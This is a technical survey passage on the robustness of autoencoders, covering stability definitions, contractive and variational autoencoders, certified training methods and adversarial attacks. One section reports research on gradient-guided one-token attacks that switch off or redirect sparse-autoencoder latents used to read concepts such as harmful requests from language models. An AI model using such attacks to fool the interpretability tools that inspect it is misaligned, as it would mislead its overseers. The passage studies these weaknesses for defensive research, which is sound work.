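The table gives each toy map's radius at (0, 0) for δ = 0.1, its Lipschitz constant, and its largest error on the clean segment.

| Map | Radius at (0, 0) | Lipschitz constant | Largest error on the clean segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | unlimited | 0 | 1 |
| Projection | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memoriser | 0.25 | none | 0.25 |

The definition compares f(x) only with f(x*), not with x*, so a constant map satisfies it for every ε and δ. Böing notes this and concludes that one has to consider robustness together with other measures. Brau and colleagues similarly note that a classifier's certificate proves that a prediction is stable throughout the neighbourhood, even if the prediction is wrong.

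The identity and the projection have the same radius, although only the projection removes noise. The ball around (0, 0) includes points that differ from it in the first coordinate, and both maps preserve that difference. If the disturbance could affect only the second coordinate, the projection's radius would be infinite and the identity's would still be 0.1.

The memoriser's radius depends on the reference input. It is 0.25 at each of the five training points, 0.05 at (0.2, 0) and zero midway between training points. Its average over the clean segment is 0.125, which is still larger than the radius of the identity or the projection.

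### Combining stability with a measure of fidelity

The simplest remedy is to measure the error at the reference input as well. If f is ε-δ robust at x* and its error there is e*, then f maps every input in the ball to within δ + e* of x*. When x* is the clean signal behind a noisy input, this sum bounds the recovery error.

One reference input is not enough, however. The constant map has no error at (0, 0), so it passes this test with a perfect score, but it fails at a second reference input, (1, 0), where its error is 1. Some reference inputs also have to come from outside the training set, because the memoriser would pass at all five training points, with zero error and a larger radius than the projection. At (0.25, 0), which is not a training point, the memoriser has an error of 0.25 and a radius of zero.

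For classifiers, Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that a random input is both correctly classified and robust at radius ε. An autoencoder version would count the held-out clean signals at which the error is at most τ and the radius is at least ε. It requires choosing τ, δ and ε, while the classifier version requires only ε.

Böing's experiments illustrate such a joint reading on trained networks. He trained autoencoders with codes of five numbers on five real datasets, used the average signal of each class as a reference input, and set δ to 0.1. Every radius was below 0.1, the radius of the identity map, so each network magnified some disturbance in L∞. Even a projection that never increases L2 distances can do this, so the result is a weaker criticism of the networks than it sounds. For example, the L2 projection onto the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) has an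 L∞ constant of 1.2, which gives a radius of 0.083 for the same δ.

Penalising differences between neighbouring affine pieces during training roughly doubled the radius compared with the other training methods. Two further measurements count against a collapse towards a constant map, which could have produced the same gain. The networks trained with this penalty also had among the lowest worst-case errors on most of the datasets, and classifiers given only their codes were about as accurate as with the other training methods.

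Böing also trained denoising autoencoders on sine curves with different amounts of noise. More noise gave a larger radius on average, but the radius varied widely among the ten networks trained at each noise level.

A more direct way to rule out collapse is to limit contraction during training. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps distances from shrinking or growing too much. Limiting contraction makes sense along the clean set, where different signals should stay apart. But limiting it in every direction for the whole autoencoder would also rule out the projection, which removes noise by mapping (0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0) to the same point.

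## Stability of the code

Many users of an autoencoder keep only the encoder after training. They plot the codes, cluster them, pass them to a classifier or read concepts from them, so they need the code to change little when the input changes little. This requirement has the same form as ε-δ robustness, with codes in place of outputs. For every input x,

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε implies ‖E(x) − E(x*)‖ ≤ δ

An autoencoder can satisfy this condition while its reconstruction is unstable, and it can have a stable reconstruction while its code is unstable.

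### The contractive autoencoder

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, built a version of this requirement into training. To the reconstruction error at each training input x they added the penalty

λ‖J_E(x)‖_F²

Here J_E(x) is the Jacobian of the encoder, the squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty alone would favour a constant code, but a constant code gives poor reconstructions. Rifai and colleagues expected the two terms together to produce a code that responds to the directions in which the training data vary and hardly at all to other directions. The toy projection has this property because its code is the first coordinate and does not depend on the second.

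For a linear encoder, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. For an encoder whose units apply a sigmoid, a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the penalty is

Σᵢ (zᵢ(1 − zᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

Training can also reduce the norm of the encoder's Jacobian by pushing code units close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. On handwritten digits, 86 per cent of the contractive autoencoder's code units were in these flat ranges, against 50 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder, and its average Jacobian norm was about 24 times smaller. Classifiers that started from the contractive encoder misclassified 1.14 per cent of test digits, against 1.78 per cent for those that started from the ordinary encoder.

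The penalty applies only at the training points. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, adds that it encourages robustness only to infinitesimal changes. The toy maps show how much the penalty leaves out. The table uses the simplest code for each map and sets λ to 1.

| Map | Code for (a, b) | Penalty at a training point | Largest code change within 0.1 of (0.25, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
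| Identity | (a, b) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | a | 1 | 0.1 |
| Memoriser | a, rounded to a training point | 0 | 0.5 |

The memoriser reconstructs the training points exactly and has zero penalty at them, so it minimises the contractive objective for every λ. So does its ReLU version, which is flat around the training points. The projection scores worse, although its code is continuous.

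Rifai and colleagues looked beyond the training points by dividing the distance between the codes of two inputs by the distance between the inputs. For the contractive autoencoder, this ratio was small for inputs close to a validation image and rose with distance, up to roughly the largest distance between two training examples. They point out that a constant ratio would be useless, because the encoder would only have scaled everything down.

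### Rescaling the code

Scaling down the code is easy. Multiply the code by c and let the decoder divide by c before it does anything else:

E_c(x) = cE(x) and D_c(z) = D(z/c)

Then D_c(E_c(x)) = D(E(x)) for every x. The reconstruction error, the worst-case error and the robustness radius stay the same, but every partial derivative of the encoder scales by c, so the penalty scales by c². With c = 0.01, the penalty falls to a ten-thousandth of its former value. For the toy identity it becomes 0.0002, and an input change of 0.1 moves the code by at most 0.001, although the output still moves by up to 0.1.

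With c = 100, the same argument gives a sensitive code and an unchanged reconstruction. Measuring code changes relative to the spread of the codes on clean data would rule out both cases, but the code can still be more sensitive than the reconstruction, because the decoder may not use all of the code. Suppose the encoder sends (a, b) to (a, 100b) and the decoder returns (a, 0). The autoencoder is the projection, so changing b has no effect on the output. But changing b by 0.1 moves the code by 10, while the codes of the clean segment are at most 2 apart.

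Relating the stability of the code to that of the reconstruction requires bounds on the decoder. If the decoder has Lipschitz constant L, a code change of δ moves the output by at most Lδ. If the decoder maps any two codes to outputs at least m times as far apart, an output change of δ implies a code change of at most δ/m. Rescaling the code by c divides both L and m by c.

The choice of penalty depends on which stability the user needs. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, show that training on inputs with a little Gaussian noise approximately penalises the Jacobian of the whole map f, provided the reconstruction error is small. They prefer to penalise the encoder because they intend to discard the decoder. Rescaling the code does not change a penalty on the whole map, but such a penalty also leaves the code's scale undetermined.

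Rifai and colleagues limited rescaling by tying the weights, so the decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix. Multiplying the encoder's weights by c then multiplies the decoder's by c as well, and the decoder no longer undoes the change. In the toy problem, the tied version of the projection returns (c²a, 0). Its error at (1, 0) is 1 − c² for c below 1, so shrinking the code increases the error.

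Tied weights can also link the two kinds of stability. Take an encoder with one layer, E(x) = φ(Wx + b), where φ is a ReLU or a sigmoid, and a decoder Wᵀz + b′. For any two inputs x and y,

‖E(x) − E(y)‖₂² ≤ ‖x − y‖₂ · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂

This holds because each code unit changes in the same direction as its weighted sum, and by no more than that sum does. The squared code change is therefore at most the inner product of the change in the weighted sums and the change in the code. With tied weights, that equals the inner product of x − y and f(x) − f(y), which the right-hand side bounds. In such a network, a stable reconstruction guarantees a stable code. The proof does not cover deeper networks, or decoders that end in a sigmoid, as the decoders in the 2011 experiments did.

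### The encoder as a projection

Even with a fixed scale, some inputs have no reliable code. Hauschultz, Detlefsen and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Is an encoder within reach?*. The decoder's possible outputs form its range, which is usually a curved surface. For a given decoder, the best encoder sends each input to the code of the nearest point in that range, so a trained encoder approximates a nearest-point projection. Some inputs have several nearest points, so the encoder returns one code when another would be equally good.

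Suppose that the decoder maps an angle θ to the point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle. The centre is equally far from every point of the circle, so its code is arbitrary. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) proves that the nearest point is unique for almost every input, but the code is also unstable near the exceptions. Moving from (0.05, 0) to (−0.05, 0) changes the angle of the nearest point by half a turn. Moving from (0.05, 0) to (0.05, 0.01) changes it by 0.2 radians, about 20 times as much as a step of the same length along the circle.

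The reach of a set is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the set has a unique nearest point in it. In L2, the circle's reach is 1, its radius. A straight line has infinite reach, and the toy memoriser's five outputs have a reach of 0.25. (In L∞, nearest points may not be unique even for a line.) One tight bend or near-contact between two parts of a surface can make the reach small everywhere, so Hauschultz and colleagues define a local version, the pointwise normal reach. At a point p of the range M it is

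r(p) = inf { ‖p − q‖₂² / (2‖N(q − p)‖₂) : q in M }

where N keeps only the part of q − p perpendicular to the surface at p. If the reconstruction error at x is at least r(f(x)), the nearest point may not be unique.

Hauschultz and colleagues estimated the local reach for an autoencoder that compresses photographs of celebrities' faces into 128 numbers. For almost all validation images, the reconstruction error exceeded the estimated reach. The estimate can only be too high, so these images are also outside the true local reach. Some may still have a unique nearest point, but the test cannot confirm this. In an experiment on handwritten digits, training with a penalty on errors larger than the reach brought many more images within the reach but slightly increased reconstruction error. The method requires too much computation for large networks.

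A code can also be unstable where the nearest point is unique. If the angle code runs from −π to π, two neighbouring points on either side of (−1, 0) have codes almost 2π apart, although the autoencoder reproduces both exactly. A continuous encoder avoids this jump only by failing to reproduce part of the circle. *Why should autoencoders work?* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of datasets, the largest reconstruction error is at least the reach of the dataset. For the circle and a one-number code, this error is therefore at least 1. An autoencoder can confine its large errors to a small part of the data, but only if its output changes rapidly there.

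### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models rely on codes more directly than most. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector of activations that a language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). Its code has many more numbers than its input, often tens of thousands or more, but nearly all of them are zero for any given token. These numbers are called latents or features, and researchers label each one with the concept shared by the texts that activate it most strongly, such as harmful requests. The decoder adds up one direction for each active latent. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, note that these directions conventionally have length 1, which rules out the rescaling trick.

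For a label to be trusted, the latent should stay active when a text changes slightly but keeps its meaning. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (first titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*), Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) define robustness as the largest change in the code over all texts within a given number of token edits of the original. They assume that the difference in meaning between two texts is roughly proportional to the number of edits. This is doubtful for single-word edits, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

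Their attack changes or appends one token, chosen by a gradient-guided search. They tested it on sparse autoencoders for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, with 200 pairs of texts for each combination of model and dataset. They compared two codes by counting how many of their most active latents they shared. For Gemma2-9B, one token reduced the overlap with the original code to between 20 and 30 per cent. An attack aimed at a particular unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's code. Attacks on individual latents switched off about 90 per cent of the latents they targeted.

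Such a test measures the language model as well as the sparse autoencoder, because the changed token alters the model's activations before they reach the autoencoder. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful. After the attack, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The broad property therefore remained detectable in the activations, but finer details that the latents represent may have been lost.

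Ordinary rewording changes the code less. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, 66 to 73 per cent of the most active latents remained the same, and the five most active never switched off. The changes were therefore among weaker latents, which the overlap measure weights the same as strong ones.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested individual latents. For each one, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate the latent, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored well on interpretability, 82 (6 per cent) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79 per cent of a sample of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, so poor texts do not explain most of the failures. The failure rate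 may be higher among latents in general, because the test excluded 79 per cent of the latents first sampled, including rarely active ones and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

Rare latents are less stable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents and set the rest to zero. They varied this number and the length of the code separately, using activations from the language model GPT-2. As the number kept rose from 32 to 128, the reconstruction error fell, but so did the probability that a rare latent stayed active under paraphrase, from 0.645 to 0.497. The length of the code made almost no difference. In this study, choosing the network with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore select the least stable rare latents.

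The instability comes from the cutoff between kept and discarded latents. When more latents are kept, the scores on either side of the cutoff are closer together, and a small change can reverse their order. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94 per cent dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest from it. Huang and colleagues then trained the network to keep active latents ranked above the discarded latents with the closest scores, which raised the stability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts.

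The cutoff also allows an exact calculation. If the score of latent i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ for an activation vector h, a kept latent i and a discarded latent j can change places only if h moves in L2 by at least

(scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂

The smallest value over all such pairs is the distance h can move before the selection can change. This certifies the selection against changes to the activations. Certifying it against changes to the text also requires a bound on how far the language model moves h in response.

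A latent can switch off without this being a serious failure. Bolik and colleagues added up to five compatible adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and checked whether the latents originally active on the noun stayed active. Across 200 such sequences and models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, typically 20 to 60 per cent of them switched off, although the noun still named the same kind of object. In the smallest model, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active at earlier layers had a value close to zero on the noun, so the adjective had not strongly suppressed them. Recording only whether a latent is active will therefore show more instability than also recording its strength.

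A latent can also activate when its concept is absent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined latents that appeared to respond to reasoning. Inserting three tokens associated with such a latent into a 64-token passage without reasoning strongly activated it. These latents apparently respond mostly to particular words.

Retraining disturbs the code by changing the encoder rather than the input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared networks trained from different random starting points. About 64 per cent of latents recurred when the network kept 64 latents per token, 56 per cent when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the latents that fail to recur contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in subspaces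 that do recur. Different runs may therefore represent the same information with different sets of directions.

### Superposition

Language models are thought to represent more concepts than their activation vectors have dimensions, which is one motivation for sparse autoencoders. In this arrangement, called superposition, the concepts' directions must overlap, so changing one concept also affects the readings of others. The overlap does little harm if few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can exploit it. In small models, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.99 between the number of features per dimension and vulnerability to attack. The models differed in how rarely their features were active, which could also affect vulnerability in other ways.

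The same study found that training on attacked inputs reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) investigated the reason using a tied-weight autoencoder that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers. Half of the training loss came from clean inputs and half from inputs altered to increase reconstruction error. In one experiment, 30 features had values of up to 6 and the other 70 had values of up to 0.2. The network trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none.

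Elimadi concludes that this training reduces superposition by discarding features that do not survive attack, which leaves fewer to fit into the code. The experiment's design makes that outcome likely, because the attacks had an L2 size one tenth of the average input's, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, which is more than four times the largest value of a weak feature. The clean separation may not occur when features vary gradually in strength. The result does show how a network can gain stability by ceasing to represent part of its input. This barely increases the squared error, because the lost features are small.

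### Two codebooks for one code

Some systems divide the space of codes into labelled cells and treat each label as a symbol. One codebook, fitted to the encoder, determines which symbol a code is written as, and another, fitted to the decoder, determines which symbol it is read as. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, proved that the two codebooks can disagree completely with no sign of it in the usual training statistics.

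The proof constructs two variational autoencoders. With three symbols, the space of codes is a square of nine cells, with a row for each written symbol and a column for each read symbol. One network places the three data items in the diagonal cells, so the written and read symbols always agree. The other places them in three cells off the diagonal, one in each row and column, so the symbols never agree. Both networks reconstruct every item perfectly and use each symbol equally often. The two networks also have the same likelihood for every item and generate the same distribution of new data.

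Like rescaling, rearranging the code can be offset by adjusting the decoder to match. Training a variational autoencoder pulls the codes towards a set distribution, the prior, which fixes their overall scale but not their arrangement. Hayashi shows that any reversible rearrangement that preserves the prior leaves the reconstruction and the likelihood unchanged, although it can change the agreement.

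Agreement can also depend on where the codes come from. For a network trained on handwritten digits, agreement was 0.770 on the codes of real images and 0.525 on codes drawn from the prior, which the network uses to generate new images. A table that counts each pair of written and read symbols shows these disagreements. In the constructed example, it also shows how to relabel the symbols to make them match.

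## Robustness when the reconstruction is random

A variational autoencoder can give a different output each time it receives the same input. Its encoder computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each of the k numbers in the code, then draws the code from the corresponding Gaussian distribution:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · η

η is a list of k independent standard normal numbers, one for each number in the code. The decoder D is deterministic, so all the randomness in D(z) comes from η.

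ε-δ robustness usually fails for such a network, even when ε is zero. Take a random version of the toy projection that encodes (a, b) as a + 0.1η and decodes z as (z, 0). At the input (0, 0) its output is (0.1η, 0), which lies within 0.1 of the origin in 68 per cent of draws and within 0.3 in 99.7 per cent. A normal number has no upper limit, so no δ covers every draw. A decoder that ends in a sigmoid has bounded outputs, but the smallest δ that covers every draw may be close to the full range of pixel values. A useful definition therefore has to state how often the output may leave the tolerance.

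Users can avoid the problem by decoding the mean μ(x) instead of sampling a code. The network is then an ordinary autoencoder and the earlier definitions apply, but this gives up any protection the noise provides.

### r-robustness

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, proposed the first robustness criterion for these networks. At an input x, a network f with random output is r-robust to a perturbation v if

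P(‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > P(‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖ > r)

The number r corresponds to the output tolerance δ. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the change in output must be at most r with a probability above 0.5. This is a weak guarantee, since almost half the outputs may be arbitrarily far away. Camuto and colleagues note that one can require a probability above 1 − α instead, where α is the acceptable risk.

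For a variational autoencoder they replace the random f(x) with the fixed output D(μ(x)), the reconstruction from the mean code. The margin R at x is the radius within which the criterion holds for every perturbation. Whenever ‖v‖₂ < R,

P(‖D(μ(x + v) + σ(x) · η) − D(μ(x))‖₂ ≤ r) > 0.5

In this formula, the perturbation changes the mean but not the standard deviation. Camuto and colleagues justify this simplification by showing that attacks on networks trained on three image datasets did most of their damage by changing the mean.

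The encoder's noise sets a minimum for r. With no perturbation at all, r must exceed the median distance between the random output and D(μ(x)), which is 0.067 for the random projection. Camuto and colleagues also derive the condition

r > √(2 Tr Σ), with Σ = J_D diag(σ²) J_Dᵀ

up to terms that vanish as σ shrinks. J_D is the decoder's Jacobian, Σ approximates the covariance of the output, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. They call the condition necessary, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. It uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds t with a probability of at most its mean divided by t. For the random projection Tr Σ is 0.01, so the condition asks for r above 0.141, yet r-robustness already holds at r = 0.1.

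### When encoder noise helps

Camuto and colleagues derive a lower bound on the margin that shows how it depends on the encoder. Let P₀ be the probability that the output stays within r of D(μ(x)) when there is no perturbation. Then, to first order,

R ≥ minᵢ σᵢ(x) · Φ⁻¹(P₀) / ‖J_μ(x)‖_F

where J_μ is the Jacobian of the encoder mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The argument starts from the excess of P₀ over 0.5. An attacker uses up this excess by shifting the distribution of codes towards codes with bad outputs. The shift works fastest if a flat boundary separates good codes from bad ones and lies at right angles to the direction with the least noise. Even then the mean code has to move Φ⁻¹(P₀) standard deviations, and the encoder's Jacobian converts that distance into a change of input.

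For a ReLU encoder, the bound is exact if the perturbation stays on one affine piece and approximate otherwise. P₀ usually has to be estimated by sampling. The result is therefore a certificate only when the perturbation stays on one piece and P₀ is known exactly. For the random projection with r = 0.1, the bound is 0.048 and the true margin is 0.093.

Increasing the noise's standard deviation σ raises the factor σ in the bound but lowers P₀, and no margin remains once P₀ falls to 0.5. Suppose the toy decoder has a defect and returns (z + 1, 0) for codes between 0.03 and 0.04 and (z, 0) for all others. Let r = 0.1 and let the input be (0, 0).

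- Without noise, the margin is 0.03, because an attacker can move the code into the defective strip.
- With a standard deviation of 0.02, the code lands in the strip in at most 20 per cent of draws, wherever the attacker puts the mean. The margin rises to almost 0.1.
- With a standard deviation of 0.2, the output stays within 0.1 of the reference in only 36 per cent of draws before any attack, so there is no margin.

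Noise averages out small defects, but it doesn't help when there are none. It lowers the intact projection's margin from 0.1 without noise to 0.093 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Camuto and colleagues added a constant of up to 1 to the encoder's standard deviation, and larger constants gave larger margins. The networks were trained with this extra noise, so part of the gain may come from their decoders learning to tolerate it. They also varied β, the weight of the training term that pulls the codes' distribution towards the prior. A larger β gave more noise, a smaller encoder Jacobian and larger margins. But too large a β ruined the reconstructions, and r-robustness then failed even on unperturbed inputs.

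### Margins fixed before training

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound that a designer can set in advance, whereas the bound above describes an existing network. Two independent random outputs, one for x + v and one for x, must differ by at most r with a probability above 1 − α. This requirement is slightly stricter because both outputs are random. For the random projection at α = 0.5, the smallest possible r rises from 0.067 to 0.095.

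The proof assumes Gaussian noise that is independent across the numbers in the code, and L2 Lipschitz constants L_μ for the encoder mean, L_σ for its standard deviation and L_D for the decoder. If σ is the same for every input, L_σ drops out and the margin at every input is at least

√(α(r/L_D)² − 4‖σ‖₂²) / L_μ

provided that the number under the root is positive. The outputs can differ by more than r only if the codes differ by more than r/L_D. The average squared distance between the codes is at most L_μ²‖v‖₂² + 4‖σ‖₂², and Markov's inequality turns this average into a bound on the probability. Setting the bound equal to α and solving for ‖v‖₂ gives the margin. The formula is a little pessimistic, since the noise contributes exactly 2‖σ‖₂² to the average. Barrett and colleagues also give a second bound, based on the tail of the chi-squared distribution, and use whichever is larger.

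If σ depends on the input, the margin is the largest ‖v‖₂ that satisfies

(L_μ² + L_σ²)‖v‖₂² + 4L_σ‖σ(x)‖₂‖v‖₂ + 4‖σ(x)‖₂² ≤ α(r/L_D)²

The paper's solution of this inequality omits the square on ‖σ(x)‖₂ in the last term on the left, though the proof includes it. Rescaling the code changes neither margin, because its effects on the encoder and decoder cancel.

To enforce the Lipschitz constants during training, Barrett and colleagues replace each weight matrix with a nearby one that does not lengthen vectors, then scale each layer's output. They also replace ReLU with an operation that sorts numbers within small groups, because ReLU limits what a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can represent.

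Their experiments on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, used r = 8, α = 0.5 and Lipschitz constants from 5 to 12. The proved margins were positive and never exceeded those estimated by attack, but were often much smaller. With ‖σ‖₂ = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 0.22 if all the constants are 5 and 0.053 if they are 10. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, an input change of 0.22 is 0.008 per pixel, while an output change of 8 is 0.29 per pixel. The guarantee therefore allows a large change in the output after a tiny change in the input, and covers only half the draws.

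The constrained networks were more robust to attack than the proofs guaranteed. Their estimated margins were larger on average than those of an ordinary variational autoencoder. Smaller constants increased the margins but worsened the reconstructions. Barrett and colleagues found that constants below about 5 harmed the reconstructions too much, while constants above about 10 left the networks about as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

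### Bounding an error instead of a change

Like ε-δ robustness, r-robustness does not rule out a constant output. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, avoid this weakness by bounding an error. Their method, CIVET, takes a region A of inputs around a training image x* and looks for a threshold τ such that, for every x in A,

P(M(f(x)) ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α

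The function M measures recovery error, which is the error of an output against a fixed target. For images, the target is the unperturbed x*. The probability applies to each input separately, so the guarantee assumes an attacker must choose the input before the network draws its noise.

CIVET reduces this problem to one about the decoder alone. Suppose a set S of codes has probability at least 1 − α under every code distribution the encoder can produce from A. If the decoder's error is at most τ everywhere in S, then the output's error is at most τ with probability at least 1 − α. Any such S gives a valid bound, but a needlessly large S gives a loose one, and the set of all codes usually gives a useless one.

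The calculation begins with interval bound propagation, which carries a range for every number through the layers of the encoder. It produces a range for each mean and each standard deviation. CIVET then builds S as a box. For a single code number with mean between μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviation at most s, the box runs from μ₁ − ζ to μ₂ + ζ. The distributions most likely to fall outside it have the largest standard deviation and a mean at either end of the range, so ζ only has to satisfy

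Φ(ζ/s) − Φ(−(μ₂ − μ₁ + ζ)/s) = 1 − α

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal number is below u. A binary search finds ζ. Interval bound propagation through the decoder then bounds the error over the box.

Xu and colleagues give an example with means from 0 to 1, standard deviations from 1 to 2 and α = 0.05. The search returns ζ = 3.54, so the box runs from −3.54 to 4.54. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the code falls inside the box with probability Φ(1.77) − Φ(−2.27) = 0.95. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the probability is above 0.999.

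Suppose the decoder returns max(0, z)/2 and the target is 0.5. Over the box, the output ranges from 0 to 2.27, so the error is at most 1.77 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This bound is higher than the true threshold of 1.645 because the box also excludes very low codes, for which this decoder's error is not large.

Longer codes make the boxes looser. For the box to contain all k independent numbers in a code with probability 1 − α, CIVET makes each number's interval contain it with probability (1 − α)^(1/k). For k = 32 and α = 0.05 that is 99.84 per cent, so even when the mean is known, the box extends about 3.2 standard deviations on either side of it, compared with 1.96 for a single number. The box's corners contain codes that the encoder almost never draws, yet the decoder's bound must cover them. Xu and colleagues suggest that other shapes could fit more closely.

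A bound on the error implies a bound on the change. If two independent outputs are each within distance τ of the target with probability at least 1 − α, they are within 2τ of each other with probability at least 1 − 2α. Conversely, adding the error of the reference output D(μ(x*)) to r turns r-robustness into an error bound, as with ε-δ robustness.

### What certified training achieves

Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so CIVET can train a network to have a small bound. It adds the bounds for three boxes, with α equal to 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, to the usual training loss. The smallest box has the greatest weight, because extending a box far into the tails captures little extra probability but makes the bound much looser.

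Xu and colleagues compared this with standard training and with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The table gives mean squared pixel errors on the MNIST test set. The certified error is the average proved bound at α = 0.05, for L∞ perturbations of up to ε. The last two columns give the errors under two kinds of attack.

| ε | Training | Clean error | Certified error | Latent-space attack | Maximum-damage attack |
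|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0652 | 0.0873 |
| 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0093 | 0.0102 |
| 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1884 | 0.0764 | 0.0922 |
| 0.3 | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0972 | 0.0154 | 0.0386 |
| 0.3 | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0274 | 0.0163 | 0.0261 |

At ε = 0.1, CIVET reduced the certified error to a sixteenth of its value under standard training, while the clean error rose by 17 per cent. A squared error of 0.0089 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or an L2 distance of about 2.6 for the whole image. Two outputs for inputs in the region are then within 5.3 of each other with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This is a much stronger guarantee than a change of at most 8 in half the draws, but the networks had different architectures and the regions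 differ in shape.

Xu and colleagues also trained Lipschitz-constrained networks and evaluated them by their own criterion. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the Lipschitz network had a lower certified error than a CIVET network with fully connected layers (0.0486 against 0.0507) but a higher clean error (0.0064 against 0.0043). CIVET had the lower certified error in the other three comparisons. The margin was wide on CIFAR-10, where the certified errors for changes of up to 8/255 were 0.0153 for CIVET and 0.0267 for the Lipschitz network.

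The gains require more computation. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, standard training took 45 minutes, adversarial training 68, Lipschitz training 73 and CIVET 296. Most of the extra time was spent passing three boxes through the decoder. A version with one box took 86 minutes and reached a certified error of 0.0219, still lower than the Lipschitz network's. Its clean error was 0.0075, compared with 0.0062 for three boxes and 0.0041 for standard training.

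CIVET also works when the target is not the input. In one test, a variational autoencoder used measurements of the radio channel from a device to a base station to predict the channel in the opposite direction. With perturbations of up to 25 per cent of the average signal amplitude, the certified signal-to-noise ratio was 13.88 decibels for CIVET, 3.17 for adversarial training and −2.35 for standard training. A higher ratio is better, and a negative ratio means the error is larger than the signal. On clean measurements, the ratio was about 2 decibels lower for CIVET than for standard training.

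### Attacks as searches for counterexamples

The two attacks in the table look for different failures. A latent-space attack chooses a target image x_t and searches the allowed perturbations for one that makes the code distribution of x + v as close as possible to that of x_t. If it succeeds, the decoder produces something like the target. A maximum-damage attack has no target and searches for

the v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises ‖D(z_v) − D(z)‖₂

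where z_v and z are codes drawn for x + v and x. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, adapt both attacks to ordinary autoencoders by using codes in place of distributions. The maximum-damage attack is then a direct search for a counterexample to ε-δ robustness, since one output further than δ from f(x) refutes the property.

When the network is random, a single output that moves by more than r does not disprove r-robustness, because the definition allows some outputs to do so. The tester has to hold the perturbation fixed, draw many codes and estimate how often the output moves by more than r. Camuto and colleagues estimate margins in this way. They start with a large perturbation radius, run several maximum-damage attacks within it and sample the outputs, then shrink the radius until the outputs stay within r more than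 half the time. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too high, because the attacks may miss the worst perturbation.

Attacks can fall far short of finding the most damaging perturbation. They follow the gradient of the damage, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that this gradient can almost vanish inside a network because some layers have weight matrices that shrink certain directions nearly to zero. The search then stalls at a mediocre perturbation, and the network looks more robust than it is.

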